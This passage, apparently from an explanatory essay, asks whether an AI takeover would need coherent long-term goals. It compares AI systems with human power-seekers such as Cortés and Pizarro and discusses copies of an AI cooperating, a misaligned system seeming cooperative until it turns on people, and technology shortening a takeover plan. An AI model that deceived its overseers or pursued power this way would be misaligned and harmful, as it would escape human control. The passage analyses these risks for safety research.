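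People also get help staying coherent. Ruth wakes up every morning with the same memories, reputation and friends, all of which remind her that she wants to be mayor. An AI system may begin each conversation with none of these, unless its developers give it a memory. It could be more intelligent than Ruth in every conversation and still be unable to run a campaign.

Human power also depends on other people's cooperation. A ruler needs soldiers, officials and tax collectors, who can keep a policy going while the ruler is distracted, as German officials did when they worked out what Hitler would want. An AI system without willing helpers would need to be more coherent itself, or it might get help from its own copies. Carlsmith thinks copies are more likely than different systems to share long-term goals, but notes that each copy might want power only for itself.

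Dependence on others also limits erratic leaders, because followers can desert them. In experiments, people preferred to give power to those who kept to their goals. If an AI system needs human help, its incoherence may therefore protect people. Sohl-Dickstein similarly argues that people would notice an incoherent system's faults at every stage of its development, whereas a coherent system with a wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on them. But a system that no longer needed human help could behave erratically without losing its power.

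Some people gained power mainly through advantages that have little to do with coherence. Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* examines Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to seize the main ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo attributes the three men's success to better technology and greater skill and experience in strategy and diplomacy. Cortés and Pizarro also had many local allies, and European diseases killed huge numbers of their opponents.

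None of these explanations requires Cortés to have been more coherent than the Aztec emperor Moctezuma. The conquests therefore suggest that a large enough advantage of another kind can make exceptional coherence unnecessary. They don't show that a very erratic person could have done the same, because all three men kept up their campaigns for years.

Better technology could also reduce the coherence a takeover requires by shortening the plan. Suppose it let an AI system do in 100 steps what would otherwise take 1,000. With the same 1 per cent chance of giving up at each step, the system's chance of finishing would rise from about 1 in 23,000 to more than 1 in 3.
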